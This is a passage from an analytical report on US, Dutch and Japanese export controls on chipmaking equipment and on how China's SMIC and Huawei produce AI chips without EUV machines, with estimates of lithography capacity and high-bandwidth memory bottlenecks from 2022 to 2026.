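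BIS also controlled exports by end use, to cover items its lists left out. An exporter now needed a licence for any item under American export law if it knew the item would help develop or make advanced chips at a factory in China. CSIS gives the thresholds as logic chips at 16 nanometres or below, working memory (DRAM) at 18 nanometres or below, and flash storage with at least 128 layers. Exporters also needed a licence for items for making chipmaking equipment in China.

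Neither control applied to foreign machines that were outside American law. BIS closed part of this gap by regulating "US persons", which includes companies as well as individuals. They now needed a licence to ship foreign equipment, such as Dutch or Japanese machines, to a Chinese factory making advanced chips, to help someone else ship it, or to service it there.

The legal basis for this last control was unusual. In 2018 Congress had authorised restrictions on Americans who support nuclear explosives, missiles, chemical and biological weapons and a few similar programmes, and these had generally applied only to people who knew they were contributing to such programmes. BIS argued that China mixes civilian and military industry so thoroughly that suppliers often cannot know. It therefore required a licence for supporting advanced chip production even when nobody knew where the chips would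 end up. CSIS calls this a novel judgment. It is also a stretch, since most advanced chips go into phones and servers. The allies that CSIS surveyed have not adopted it.

BIS would apply a presumption of denial to licence applications, except those for factories in China owned by American or allied companies, which it would judge case by case. It expected the new equipment controls to produce only about 80 extra applications a year. Perhaps few companies apply for a licence they expect BIS to refuse.

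### Why Washington did not wait

BIS considered the matter urgent and issued the rule without first asking for comments. The haste led to mistakes. A year later, when BIS replied to 43 public comments in *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), it had to narrow an entry on tungsten deposition because the original wording covered a kind of machine that chipmakers had used for more than two decades, on chips as coarse as 90 nanometres. It also had to add a method of cobalt plating that it had overlooked.

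Many companies objected that BIS had acted alone when Congress had said it preferred controls shared with other countries. They warned that Chinese customers would buy from foreign competitors, and that foreign manufacturers would "design out" American parts to avoid falling under American law. BIS replied that the danger was too urgent to wait for the Wassenaar Arrangement, and that it was acting ahead of Wassenaar, which it expected to adopt the same controls.

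The first half of that reply is reasonable, given how slowly Wassenaar works, but the second half was never realistic while Russia had a veto. Any wider agreement would have to be among the few countries that make the machines.

The United States probably made that agreement easier to reach by imposing its own controls first. American equipment makers had already taken losses, whereas in 1981 Washington had asked Komatsu for a sacrifice that it spared its own companies.

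### A private understanding and two public rules

In January 2023, officials of the three governments met in Washington and reportedly agreed to restrict sales to China of lithography machines above certain performance thresholds. The governments have never published the details, according to Fedasiuk and Torres, so the rules that followed are the best evidence of what they agreed.

Japan and the Netherlands announced their plans in March 2023. Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment that July, CSIS reports. The rule governs exports from Japan, so it affected Japanese toolmakers but not machines that ASML ships from the Netherlands.

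The Dutch government's *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023) appeared on 30 June and took effect on 1 September. It requires a licence to export certain chipmaking machines from the European Union, along with their software, technology and specially designed parts. A lithography machine that uses light of 193 nanometres or longer needs a licence if it can print features of 45 nanometres or smaller and has an overlay of 1.50 nanometres or less.

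The rule calculates the smallest feature from the wavelength of the light and the numerical aperture, a measure of how wide a cone of light the lens can focus:

smallest feature = 0.25 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The water in an immersion machine raises its numerical aperture to about 1.35, which gives 0.25 × 193 ÷ 1.35, or about 36 nanometres. A dry machine using the same light has an aperture of about 0.93, which gives about 52 nanometres. The 45-nanometre limit therefore covers immersion machines but not dry ones.

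Overlay is how accurately a machine aligns a new pattern with one it has already printed. It matters greatly in multi-patterning because the machine must place the lines of each exposure precisely between those of the last. The overlay limit therefore singled out the immersion machines best suited to making advanced chips without EUV light. ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's export control regulations announcement* (2023) identifies them as the NXT:2000i and later models.

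The Dutch rule applies to every destination outside the EU, and the government's *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023) describes it as "country-neutral". The ministry can still treat buyers differently, because it decides on each application, can attach conditions and can withdraw a licence on foreign policy grounds. It first let ASML keep shipping the restricted models to China until the end of 2023 (TMTPost's *ASML* (2023)). It then partially revoked a licence for two of them, the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i, which affected a small number of Chinese customers (ASML's *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024)).

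### Two models in the middle

ASML's NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i are also immersion machines, but the Dutch rule of 2023 doesn't cover them because their overlay is slightly too coarse. Washington wanted to restrict them as well, so in October 2023 BIS lowered the de minimis threshold for American content in such machines from the usual 25 percent to zero when they were going to a factory for advanced chips. From 17 November, a machine bound for such a factory fell under American law if it contained any American part.

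BIS exempted machines from countries that controlled the same equipment themselves. At the time only Japan did so, according to Baker McKenzie, an international law firm. ASML therefore needed an American licence to ship this equipment from the Netherlands to certain Chinese factories. Members of the Dutch parliament asked what this meant for Dutch sovereignty, and ASML struggled to deal with two licensing authorities (XM's *Dutch government retakes export control over two ASML tools from US*).

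The Dutch government's *Wijziging van de Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2024) resolved this by extending the Dutch rule to immersion machines with an overlay above 1.50 and up to 2.40 nanometres, starting on 7 September 2024. The American exception then applied to the Netherlands, so ASML could seek its licences for the two models in The Hague instead of Washington. ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024) calls this a technical change with no expected effect on the company's finances.

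| ASML machines | Dutch licence required | Separate American restriction |
|---|---|---|
| EUV | Before 2022; none shipped to China | Not needed to stop sales |
| NXT:2000i and later immersion models | From 1 September 2023 | Not needed once the Dutch rule applied |
| NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i | From 7 September 2024 | From 17 November 2023 until the Dutch took over, for advanced factories |

The Dutch regulations required licences for the most precise immersion machines from September 2023. Fedasiuk and Torres mistakenly write that Dutch controls did not cover advanced immersion machines until September 2024, and that this gave Chinese companies two years to stockpile. The two-year gap existed only for the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, and the American rule shortened it to about 13 months for advanced factories.

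### What the three legal systems can do

The 2023 rules brought the three countries' equipment lists closer together, but the underlying laws remained very different. In testimony quoted by CSIS, Kevin Wolf, a former head of American export administration, told a Senate committee in February 2023 that the new understanding would leave three gaps: Japan and the Netherlands would not restrict what their own citizens do to support advanced chipmaking in China, would not blacklist Chinese chip companies, and would not control supplies to Chinese companies that build chipmaking equipment. Dutch and Japanese firms could therefore keep selling goods and services that their American competitors could not.

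| | United States | Netherlands | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Equipment outside the Wassenaar lists** | Yes, and can single out China | Yes, under an EU provision on public security and human rights | Yes, under a 1949 trade law |
| **Named buyers** | Entity List | Only through sanctions law | List limited to weapons of mass destruction and certain military uses |
| **End use** | Includes making advanced chips | Mainly weapons of mass destruction and military uses | Weapons of mass destruction and military uses |
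| **Services by its own citizens and companies** | Includes support for advanced chipmaking in China | Only for weapons of mass destruction | Only for weapons of mass destruction |
| **Goods made abroad** | Foreign direct product and de minimis rules | No equivalent | No equivalent |
| **Usual response to applications for China** | Presumption of denial | Case by case | No presumption of denial, according to Reuters |

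The difference over services matters most for machines already in China. Under the Dutch rule, ASML needs a licence to send specially designed parts, software or technology for a listed machine, which gives the Dutch government some control over repairs. It is harder to stop an engineer who arrives with general skills and ordinary tools. The Dutch government (2025) added a law on services connected with strategic goods as a second legal basis for the rule from 1 April 2025. Servicing has since become a major dispute between the United States and its allies.

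Japan's lack of authority over goods made abroad has already weakened one of its controls. In July 2019 Japan began to require individual licences for exports to South Korea of fluorinated polyimide, hydrogen fluoride and related chemicals used in electronics. Japanese companies responded by making the chemicals at their subsidiaries in South Korea, according to a World Bank analysis cited by CSIS. This was legal and defeated much of the rule's purpose. Moving production of a lithography machine abroad would be far harder, but companies could do the same with parts and simpler equipment.

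These legal differences don't fully explain why Japan and the Netherlands took so long, since both governments acted under powers they already had. CSIS leaves open whether American diplomacy or the allies' reluctance was more to blame.

### One chip inside the machine

By late 2024 BIS had found that the Chinese organisations it was worried about were still buying foreign equipment that depended on American technology. On 2 December it announced two new rules. The first added 140 names to the Entity List and gave 16 new or existing entries a "footnote 5", according to Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024). The footnote marks organisations that BIS links to advanced chip production.

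The second rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), extended American law to many more foreign-made machines. It applies to the most advanced equipment going to anyone in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. It also applies to a longer list of equipment, including less advanced machines, if a footnote 5 organisation is involved in the deal.

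The new rule applies the tests from the Huawei rules to the machine itself and also considers its components. A foreign machine on these lists now falls under American law if it contains any component from a plant that relies on American-derived equipment. The component can be a chip, and every modern chipmaking machine contains chips. BIS presumes that every chip in the world was made using at least one American tool. An exporter who disagrees has to resolve the question before shipping. BIS also set the de minimis threshold to zero for listed machines containing an American chip.

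The 2024 rule goes much further than the 25 percent test, which had not helped officials trying to stop ASML's EUV sale to China. A chip worth a few dollars can now be enough to bring a tool under US export controls.

BIS created two exemptions from this power. The first generally covers exports from a list of countries, including the Netherlands and Japan, whose governments belong to multilateral control regimes and have the authority to restrict this equipment. The second covers exports of the most advanced machines from any other country that adopts equivalent controls. Companies with a parent in China or another embargoed country cannot use either.

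The exemption gives other governments a reason to adopt controls of their own. A country that restricts its exporters normally loses business to countries that don't, but refusing to cooperate doesn't protect those sales if American law will restrict the exporters anyway. The government is then mostly choosing whether its own officials or the US Commerce Department will issue the licences. The Dutch government benefits from issuing them itself because its officials can then weigh ASML's interests, grant exceptions and negotiate with Beijing.

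The NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i were an early test of this incentive. The Netherlands adopted its own restriction within ten months of the American one taking effect, and recovered control over the licences. This is what one would expect if the incentive worked, but it doesn't prove that the exemption caused the decision, because the Dutch government gave its own security reasons and was already tightening its rules.

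South Korea was in a weaker position. According to CSIS, the December rules restricted its chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), though it might be exempted if it adopted equivalent controls. The memory control covers memory that transfers more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre of its area. Every HBM stack in production at the time exceeded that limit, including those made by SK hynix and Samsung.

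The incentive has some weaknesses. A country can require licences for the same machines as the United States but grant far more licences, since only its controls have to be equivalent. Some countries on the exempt list qualify because they have the power to restrict equipment, whether or not they use it. The threat behind the offer also depends on foreign companies and governments accepting that one chip can bring a Dutch or Korean machine under American law. The old argument that goods have no nationality is stronger here than it was against the Huawei rules, which concerned factories full of American equipment.

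BIS did stop companies from avoiding the rule by shipping from a less restrictive country, the practice that had weakened Japan's chemical controls. A Dutch or Japanese company needs an American licence to send certain machines, including the class that contains the NXT:1980i, to a footnote 5 organisation from a subsidiary in a country outside a group of close US partners.

### Supplying a factory on conditions

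The December rules also let one organisation on the Entity List keep buying certain equipment for older chips without a licence for each purchase, as long as its suppliers report on what happens to the machines. A supplier must notify BIS 45 days before shipping and again within 30 days of installing the equipment. Every year it must confirm that the factory is not using the machines for advanced chips. If it learns that the factory has started doing so, it must tell BIS within one business day.

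Unlike a ban, this arrangement gives the factory a continuing reason to obey. It depends heavily on what suppliers can see. BIS noted in 2023 that equipment makers usually have staff at their customers' factories, who might notice a change in production. But many machines can make both older and more advanced chips, and a company can divide its work between buildings. BIS now warns exporters that if one building is advanced and production can pass through a connection to another, it will treat both as advanced unless the exporter can show otherwise.

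### What the delays cost

Chinese companies had almost eleven months of warning between the American rules of October 2022 and the start of Dutch licensing, and about half of that time came after Japan and the Netherlands had announced their plans. A Financial Times analysis of Chinese customs data, cited by CSIS, found that China imported $5 billion of chipmaking equipment in June and July 2023, compared with $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022. Most of it came from the Netherlands and Japan.

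An increase of about 70 percent just before the deadlines is good evidence of stockpiling, but it doesn't show how much of the equipment Chinese companies would have bought anyway. China was building many factories for older chips at the time, and some deliveries filled existing orders. CSIS nevertheless concludes that the delay harmed American aims.

Chinese purchases of ASML's immersion machines stayed high after the first Dutch rule took effect. Chinese buyers accounted for 70 percent of ASML's sales of these machines in 2024, according to Fedasiuk and Torres. ASML shipped 129 of them worldwide that year, so they estimate that around 90 went to China, for $5 billion to $7 billion. Most were from the NXT:1980 family, which Chinese factories can use to make advanced chips through multi-patterning.

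The delay in aligning controls explains only part of the sales to China. The Netherlands did not require a licence for the NXT:1980i until September 2024, and the American restriction covered only a limited number of advanced factories. Other Chinese companies could still buy the same model to make older chips. If all three governments had adopted the 2023 rules together in October 2022, they would have prevented the rush for the most precise machines but not most of the sales in 2024.

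The narrow scope also made the rules easier for the Dutch to accept. Although ASML depended heavily on Chinese customers, it expected no material effect on its finances from the Dutch rule of June 2023 or the extension of September 2024. The Dutch ministry expected companies to file 24 applications when the first rule began and about 20 a year after that. A broader rule would have denied China more equipment, but it would have cost the Netherlands much more.

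The Netherlands gave companies two months' notice of its first rule, but the 2024 extension took effect the day after publication. The ministry said it did this to spare the industry unnecessary harm. The short notice also left Chinese buyers almost no time to stock up.

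## 2022–2026: what Chinese factories made without EUV machines

Fedasiuk and Torres point out that in 2022, the year the broad American controls began, the Chinese foundry SMIC was already making and selling 7-nanometre chips without an EUV machine. It used the older DUV immersion machines that ASML could still ship to China, and Huawei's AI chips now depend on the same method. Huawei's chips are slower and harder to make than Nvidia's, but in 2026 a shortage of memory probably limits how many are made more than a shortage of lithography machines does.

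### Printing lines closer together than the light allows

"7-nanometre" is the name of a generation of chips, and nothing on the chip measures 7 nanometres. The tightest wiring repeats about every 40 nanometres, with a 20-nanometre line followed by a 20-nanometre gap. An immersion machine cannot print that in one exposure. Light spreads out when it passes through a pattern of narrow slits, and it spreads more widely when the slits are closer together. The lens has to catch enough of this light to reproduce the pattern on the wafer. Below a certain spacing, the light that carries the pattern misses the lens, and the wafer receives even light with no pattern. The formula in the Dutch export rule puts this limit for an immersion machine at lines about 36 nanometres wide, or a pattern that repeats every 72 nanometres.

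Multi-patterning gets around the limit by splitting the pattern. The factory first prints every second line, so the lines are 80 nanometres apart, which the machine can manage. The factory then etches those lines into a hard layer under the light-sensitive coating, applies a fresh coating and prints the remaining lines in the gaps. It has to etch between exposures because two exposures of the same coating would add up to the grey blur. Some parts of the transistors are only about 30 nanometres apart, so splitting the pattern in two isn't enough for them.

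Another version needs only one exposure to make the lines. The factory prints widely spaced lines, coats their sides with a thin film and dissolves the original lines, leaving two thin walls where each one stood. Repeating the process gives four walls per original line. The walls are evenly spaced without a second alignment, but they form only parallel stripes, so the factory needs further exposures to cut them to length. Each round of doubling also requires extra deposition and etching.

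All this takes machine time. Fedasiuk and Torres estimate that the dozen or so most critical layers of a 7-nanometre chip, which takes 80 or more lithography steps in all, need two to four exposures each on an immersion machine. They also estimate that Chinese factories use one and a half to two times as many machine hours per wafer as TSMC does with its best EUV machines.

Alignment errors are a second problem. If the second set of lines lands 2.4 nanometres off target, the coarsest overlay that the Dutch rule has covered since 2024, gaps that should all be 20 nanometres wide alternate between 17.6 and 22.4. The narrower gaps are more likely to short-circuit. Four patterns are harder to align than two because they form six pairs instead of one, and every pair has to fit.

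Owners can improve the alignment of a machine they already have. Fedasiuk and Torres write that Chinese companies bought immersion machines legally and then upgraded them. In December 2024 BIS restricted software that unlocks settings useful for multi-patterning, but Fedasiuk and Torres think this will slow China only slightly, since it already has the machines and plenty of programmers.

The extra steps also lower the yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. If each pass left 99.5 percent of the chips unharmed (an illustrative figure), 80 passes would leave 67 percent working, and 116 passes would leave 56 percent.

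### SMIC's progress since 2022

Estimates usually put the cost of SMIC's 5-nanometre process 40 to 50 percent above that of TSMC's, and the share of chips that work as low as 20 percent. Fedasiuk and Torres, writing for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, take both figures from a March 2025 item on the hardware news site TechPowerUp. The item described a process that SMIC was still finishing, so the figures are closer to industry talk than to measurements.

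More is known about N+3, the process SMIC uses in mass production. TrendForce (2025), citing the Taiwanese newspaper Commercial Times, reported that SMIC claimed about the same transistor density as TSMC's 6-nanometre process. Outsiders could examine N+3 in Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor. *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that a teardown found SMIC had again fitted more transistors into the same area, but that the chip remained well behind foreign ones in efficiency.

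The research group Epoch AI puts N+3 at 113 million transistors per square millimetre, about half the 224 million of the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its Rubin chips. Lee and Epoch AI both class N+3 as a 7-nanometre process, so it isn't clear whether it is the process that TechPowerUp reported as "5-nanometre". Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process to be only about 20 percent denser.

Lower density means less computing power from the same area of silicon. Huawei's best AI chip of 2026, the Ascend 950DT, does about half as much arithmetic per second as Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022.

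Huawei has still been making more chips. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that it shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and would ship 805,000 in 2025. These totals overstate what China's factories produced, because much of the silicon came from a stock of 2.9 million dies (the pieces cut from a wafer) that Huawei had obtained from TSMC through an intermediary. For 2026, when the stock was due to run out, Epoch AI's median estimate is 1.5 million chips.

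### What 90 machines could produce

Fedasiuk and Torres estimate that each of the roughly 90 immersion lithography machines that Chinese companies bought from ASML in 2024 can make 2.4 million passes over a wafer in a year. That is 275 wafers an hour for all 8,760 hours of the year, with no stops for maintenance or test runs. They conclude that these machines could support "several million" 7-nanometre wafers a year.

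At that rate, the 90 machines would make 216 million passes a year, or 72 for each of three million wafers. The conclusion therefore holds only if the machines never stop and the factories print many of the coarser layers on other equipment. It is better treated as an upper limit and recalculated with less generous assumptions.

If an immersion machine does useful work half the time, it makes 1.2 million passes a year. A wafer that goes through 80 steps, with twelve of its layers exposed four times instead of once, needs 116 passes, or 120 to be safe. Each machine can then handle 10,000 wafers a year, and 90 machines can handle 900,000. This estimate assumes that the factory uses immersion machines for every step, although it would normally print the coarse layers on cheaper ones.

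The number of whole dies on a round wafer depends on the die's area A and the wafer's radius r, which is 150 millimetres:

dies per wafer ≈ πr² ÷ A − 2πr ÷ √(2A)

The second term subtracts the incomplete dies at the edge. Yield also depends on area, because fatal defects land more or less at random and a large die is more likely to catch one:

yield = e^(−D × A)

Here D is the number of fatal defects per square millimetre. In Epoch AI's example, a Huawei phone chip of 137 square millimetres has a yield of 70 percent, which implies a D of about 0.0026, or one fatal defect in roughly every 4 square centimetres. The 70 percent is an assumption, but the resulting D gives much lower yields for large AI dies than for phone chips, as expected.

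Huawei's target for 2026 is up to 1.6 million Ascend dies, according to Bloomberg reporting summarised in Particle.news' *Teardowns Find TSMC and Samsung Parts in Huawei AI Chips*. The table applies the assumptions to the two die sizes that Epoch AI gives for recent Ascend chips.

| | Ascend 910C die | Ascend 950 die |
|---|---|---|
| Area | 665 mm² | 400 mm² |
| Whole dies per wafer | 80 | 143 |
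| Yield | 18% | 35% |
| Working dies per wafer | 14 | 50 |
| Wafers needed for 1.6 million dies | 113,000 | 32,000 |
| Share of the 900,000 wafers | 13% | 4% |
| Immersion machines needed | 11 | 3 |

So 3 to 11 of the 90 machines bought in a single year would be enough. With the larger die, all 90 machines together would miss the target only if yield fell to about 2 percent. Making the 1.5 million Ascend chips in Epoch AI's higher estimate, each with two dies, would take about 100,000 wafers, or a ninth of the total. The last row of the table also helps explain why Huawei moved to smaller dies, which waste far less silicon on a process with many defects.

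The weakest assumption is that all 90 machines are available to make advanced chips. Many went to factories that make older chips or memory, and nobody outside China knows the split. The estimate of 90 is also uncertain, because it applies China's share of ASML's immersion sales to the number of machines shipped. But even if only a third of the machines are in advanced factories, they could make almost three times as many wafers as Huawei needs with the larger die. China also has several hundred older DUV machines.

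Patel and colleagues separately estimate SMIC's total capacity for chips of 7 nanometres and below at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026. On the cautious assumptions above, the 90 machines alone could handle 75,000 a month, so either many of them print something else or SMIC lacks other things it needs, such as etching and inspection equipment, factory space or experienced staff. Patel said in ChinaTalk's *Dylan Breaks Huawei and Tariffs Right* that SMIC could produce millions of Ascend chips even at a yield of 20 percent.

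### Memory as the bottleneck

If lithography were the only limit, Huawei could make far more AI chips than it does. At 14 working dies per wafer, 900,000 wafers would give nearly 13 million large dies, enough for more than 6 million Ascend 910C chips. But each 910C also needs eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so that many chips would need about 50 million stacks. Patel and colleagues expected CXMT, China's main memory maker, to produce about 2 million stacks in 2026.

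Until now Huawei has relied mostly on foreign HBM. Patel and colleagues estimate that China acquired 13 million stacks before the American HBM controls took full effect at the end of 2024. Samsung supplied 11.4 million of them, including 7 million in the month between the announcement of the controls and the compliance deadline. The whole stock was enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs.

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues predicted that Huawei would make fewer Ascend chips in 2026 than in 2025, because CXMT would supply only enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for 250,000 to 300,000 of them. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 is several times that, mainly because Huawei designed a chip that doesn't need HBM.

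| Memory source | Chip | Estimated units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary low-power memory, no HBM | Ascend 950PR | 750,000 |
| HBM stockpiled before the controls or smuggled in 2025 | Ascend 910C | 430,000 |
| HBM made in China | Ascend 950DT | 240,000 |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | Ascend 950DT | 80,000 |

The 950PR's memory delivers 1.6 terabytes per second, compared with 4 for the 950DT. Slower memory matters less for processing a prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic per byte fetched, than for generating an answer, which requires fetching the model's weights repeatedly. Huawei therefore sells the 950PR for processing prompts and saves its scarce HBM for the 950DT.

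Without the 950PR, Huawei's 2026 output would be about 750,000 chips, slightly below the 805,000 of 2025. So the prediction was roughly right for chips with HBM, but it didn't account for Huawei possibly redesigning its product. The two estimates of what Chinese HBM can support are close, but they aren't independent, since Epoch AI uses wafer figures from SemiAnalysis, the research firm where Patel and colleagues work. Epoch AI also calls its smuggling numbers highly speculative.

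More recent reporting casts some doubt on the domestic figure. At the end of November, Downing (2026) reported in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that no Chinese memory maker was producing HBM in volume yet, and that Huawei was shipping HBM without naming its source. If Downing is right, either the 240,000 figure is too high or some of the memory comes from a supplier Huawei prefers not to name.

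China's requests in trade talks support the view that memory is the bottleneck. According to Patel and colleagues, Beijing asked Washington in 2025 to loosen the HBM controls but did not ask for lithography machines or better access to TSMC. Beijing may have asked only for what it thought it could get, but it presumably knows what its factories are short of.

*China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes SMIC's limited capacity as a more immediate obstacle for China's AI chipmakers than their ability to design chips. SMIC's advanced lines also make phone processors, which are smaller than AI dies and have better yields, so a wafer of them can be more profitable. The shortage of capacity can coexist with a shortage of memory. Huawei is SMIC's main customer for advanced chips, so a smaller company may well find no wafers to buy while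 Huawei has more dies than it has memory for.

Judging by Fedasiuk and Torres's figures, China could print far more logic chips than it can use, although they call logic chips the most consequential bottleneck in its AI industry. In 2026 the lack of EUV machines mainly limits how good each chip is, while the shortage of high-bandwidth memory limits how many chips Huawei can finish. Together, these limits leave Huawei far behind Nvidia. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 2026 output will equal 880,000 H100s in raw computing power, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's 23 million.

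The refusal to sell EUV machines to China may matter more at the end of the decade than it does now. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to raise its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 at the end of 2028. On that basis, Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's advantage over Huawei's domestic supply in usable HBM will shrink from 73 times to 11 times. But Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory would grow from 2.7 times to 9 times over the same period, partly because TSMC can print denser chips.

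### China's own machines

In July 2026 a Chinese company began producing immersion lithography machines. *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026), a Reuters report carried by the Straits Times, identifies it as Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned firm founded in August 2023 that has no website. The company has absorbed teams from two older lithography developers, one of them linked to Huawei. It reportedly planned to build about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, for customers including SMIC and CXMT.

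ASML's shares fell 8 percent on the first report, but the source told Reuters that the machine needed more testing and was far from matching ASML's. Analysts at JP Morgan also said that making a few machines is much easier than making machines that stay fast, accurate and reliable over thousands of wafers.

Five machines a year is very few compared with the 130 that ASML makes, as *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James 2026) notes, but it is more significant relative to Huawei's needs. If 20 Chinese machines each processed half as many wafers as the cautious estimate for ASML's, they would handle 100,000 a year, about enough for all the Ascend chips that Epoch AI expects in 2026. They would also have to align patterns as precisely as ASML's machines, which nobody has shown they can do. If they did, China could keep making AI chips at today's level even if ASML stopped selling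 and servicing machines there.

China's progress in other chipmaking equipment and materials is uneven. James (2026) reports in *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* that Chinese toolmakers are doing best in etching and deposition, and that their sales have passed those of the American company KLA. KLA is known mainly for inspection equipment, so this does not mean the Chinese toolmakers have overtaken the leaders in etching and deposition. Materials are a weak point. According to James, Chinese suppliers have less than 1 percent of the market for the light-sensitive coating that immersion machines need. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* notes that SMIC and CXMT still import large volumes of chemicals and materials that have only one source. A chipmaker with a Chinese lithography machine would still depend on these suppliers.

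Chinese EUV machines are much further off. In December 2025 Reuters reported that China had built a prototype in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen, in a project involving Huawei and thousands of engineers. According to Asia Times's summary of the report, the machine produces EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government wants chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Modern Diplomacy's *Inside China's Secret Push to Build Its Own Extreme UV Chip Machine* names the optics as a major obstacle, because China has been unable to match the precision of the German supplier Zeiss.

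In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, showed an EUV light source that it claimed had 90 percent Chinese parts. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) reports an output of 15 watts and says mass production is three to five years away. ASML's production machines use sources of 250 watts or more. Power largely determines how long each exposure takes, so a machine with a 15-watt source would print perhaps one wafer in the time that a commercial one prints 17.

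Experts interviewed in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China can build a commercially viable EUV machine within ten years. One, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University in Seoul, suspects that China's announcements of progress are partly meant to persuade the United States that its restrictions are pointless. Ahn has not heard of anyone using an earlier Chinese lithography machine, which caused a stir a few years ago, in mass production. South Korea has its own interests as a rival chipmaking country, but that track record is a good reason to wait for working chips before believing any date for a Chinese EUV machine.

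Huawei also plans to make denser chips by stacking one layer of circuits on top of another. It reports that a partly stacked phone processor in 2026 fits 54 percent more transistors into the same footprint. Most of the machines for bonding the layers are outside the export controls, according to Epoch AI, and China has long experience in chip packaging. Large AI chips are harder to stack. At the defect rate in Epoch AI's example, about half of two-layer stacks of phone dies would work, but only about 1 percent of stacks made from 800-square-millimetre dies would. Huawei doesn't plan a stacked Ascend chip until 2030.

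### Delay or acceleration

Supporters of the controls point to how far Huawei still trails Nvidia. Epoch AI attributes much of this lag to the controls and expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. The controls also limit Huawei's supply of HBM. Patel and colleagues estimated that with enough HBM for every die, Huawei could make over 5 million 910Cs in 2026 instead of 300,000.

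That estimate changes one thing and holds the rest fixed. Without any controls, Huawei could have kept ordering chips from TSMC, and SMIC might have had an EUV machine since 2019. Chinese AI companies could also have bought as many Nvidia chips as they could afford, and might not have wanted 5 million Ascends. The number of Ascend chips is therefore a poor measure of the delay. A better measure would be the total computing power available to Chinese companies, which the controls have almost certainly reduced.

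Critics think the controls gave China's chip industry a push it would not otherwise have had. IO+'s *China's all-or-nothing race for chip independence* (2025) describes the blockade as a catalyst for the EUV project. This is plausible because a Chinese factory that can buy from ASML has little reason to risk its production on an untested local machine, and without customers the local toolmaker never finds out what is wrong with its product. Once the factory fears losing its foreign supplier, it has a reason to tolerate the faults while the toolmaker fixes them.

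Something similar may be happening with software. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips but went back to Nvidia when it couldn't complete a run, even with Huawei engineers on site. Epoch AI thinks Huawei will learn from failures like this one and improve its software as the controls push more work onto Ascend.

Some of the spending data also supports the critics. According to Patel and colleagues, Huawei bought almost no chipmaking equipment in 2022 but spent $7.3 billion on it in 2024, becoming the world's fourth-largest buyer. Much of that equipment was foreign, so the spending reflects a rush to build Chinese factories more than a switch to Chinese machines.

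Chinese state media describe the result as a success and give the controls no credit for it. In *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread*, an article in the state-run Global Times, Ma (2026) presents the advances of 2026 as signs of a growing ability to innovate across the whole supply chain. One example is Huawei's decision to bring forward its next Ascend chip by three quarters, to early 2027. Huawei has only promised this date, though it has a commercial reason to meet it.

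Settling the argument would require knowing what China would have done without the controls. China wanted its own chip industry long before 2022. The state set up a large investment fund for chips in 2014, and SMEE, one of the developers that Aishengna absorbed, dates from 2002. ChatGPT appeared less than two months after the October 2022 rules and raised demand for AI chips everywhere, so Chinese investment would have grown in any case. No comparable country escaped the controls, so China can't be measured against one. Even the figures from before each rule are distorted, because companies saw the rules coming and bought early.

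Customs records show which machines China imported and when, but not what they are for. A teardown shows how densely a factory can print circuits and where the device's parts came from. It can't show how many faulty chips the factory threw away, because investigators see only the ones that worked. Estimates of how many chips were made depend on assumptions about yield that only SMIC and Huawei could check.

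China's share of ASML's revenue fell from more than a third in 2024 to roughly 16 percent in the first half of 2026. The controls could explain the drop, but so could earlier stockpiling by Chinese factories or rapid growth in ASML's sales to other countries. A switch to Chinese machines is the least likely explanation so far, since Aishengna had only just started production.

Comparing types of equipment is a more promising way to test the critics' claim that cutting China off speeds up substitution. If they are right, Chinese toolmakers should have advanced most where foreign companies stopped selling. EUV is the clearest case. China has never been able to buy a machine, and years later it has only a prototype that makes light. Chinese firms are strongest in etching and deposition, where many foreign machines remained on sale. This counts somewhat against the critics, but governments restricted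 the machines that are hardest to copy, so Chinese progress on those would have been slow anyway.

The two sides are also partly talking about different periods. The controls can reduce China's computing power in the 2020s and still leave it with a more independent chip industry in the 2030s. Anyone who expects the most important advances in AI within a few years will think that a good trade-off. If AI develops over decades, the trade-off looks much worse, because the United States and its allies will have given up a chokepoint they could have used later.

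## 2022–2026: controls on chip design software and foundry orders

To make an AI chip, a company needs EDA software to design it and a foundry that will accept the order. The United States has restricted access to both. Three US-based vendors dominate the market for design software and their customers need them continually, so the software seems an excellent chokepoint. But BIS has cut off nearly all Chinese customers only once, for about six weeks in 2025. It issued its rules for foundry orders after millions of dies made by TSMC had ended up with Huawei.

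### How engineers design a chip

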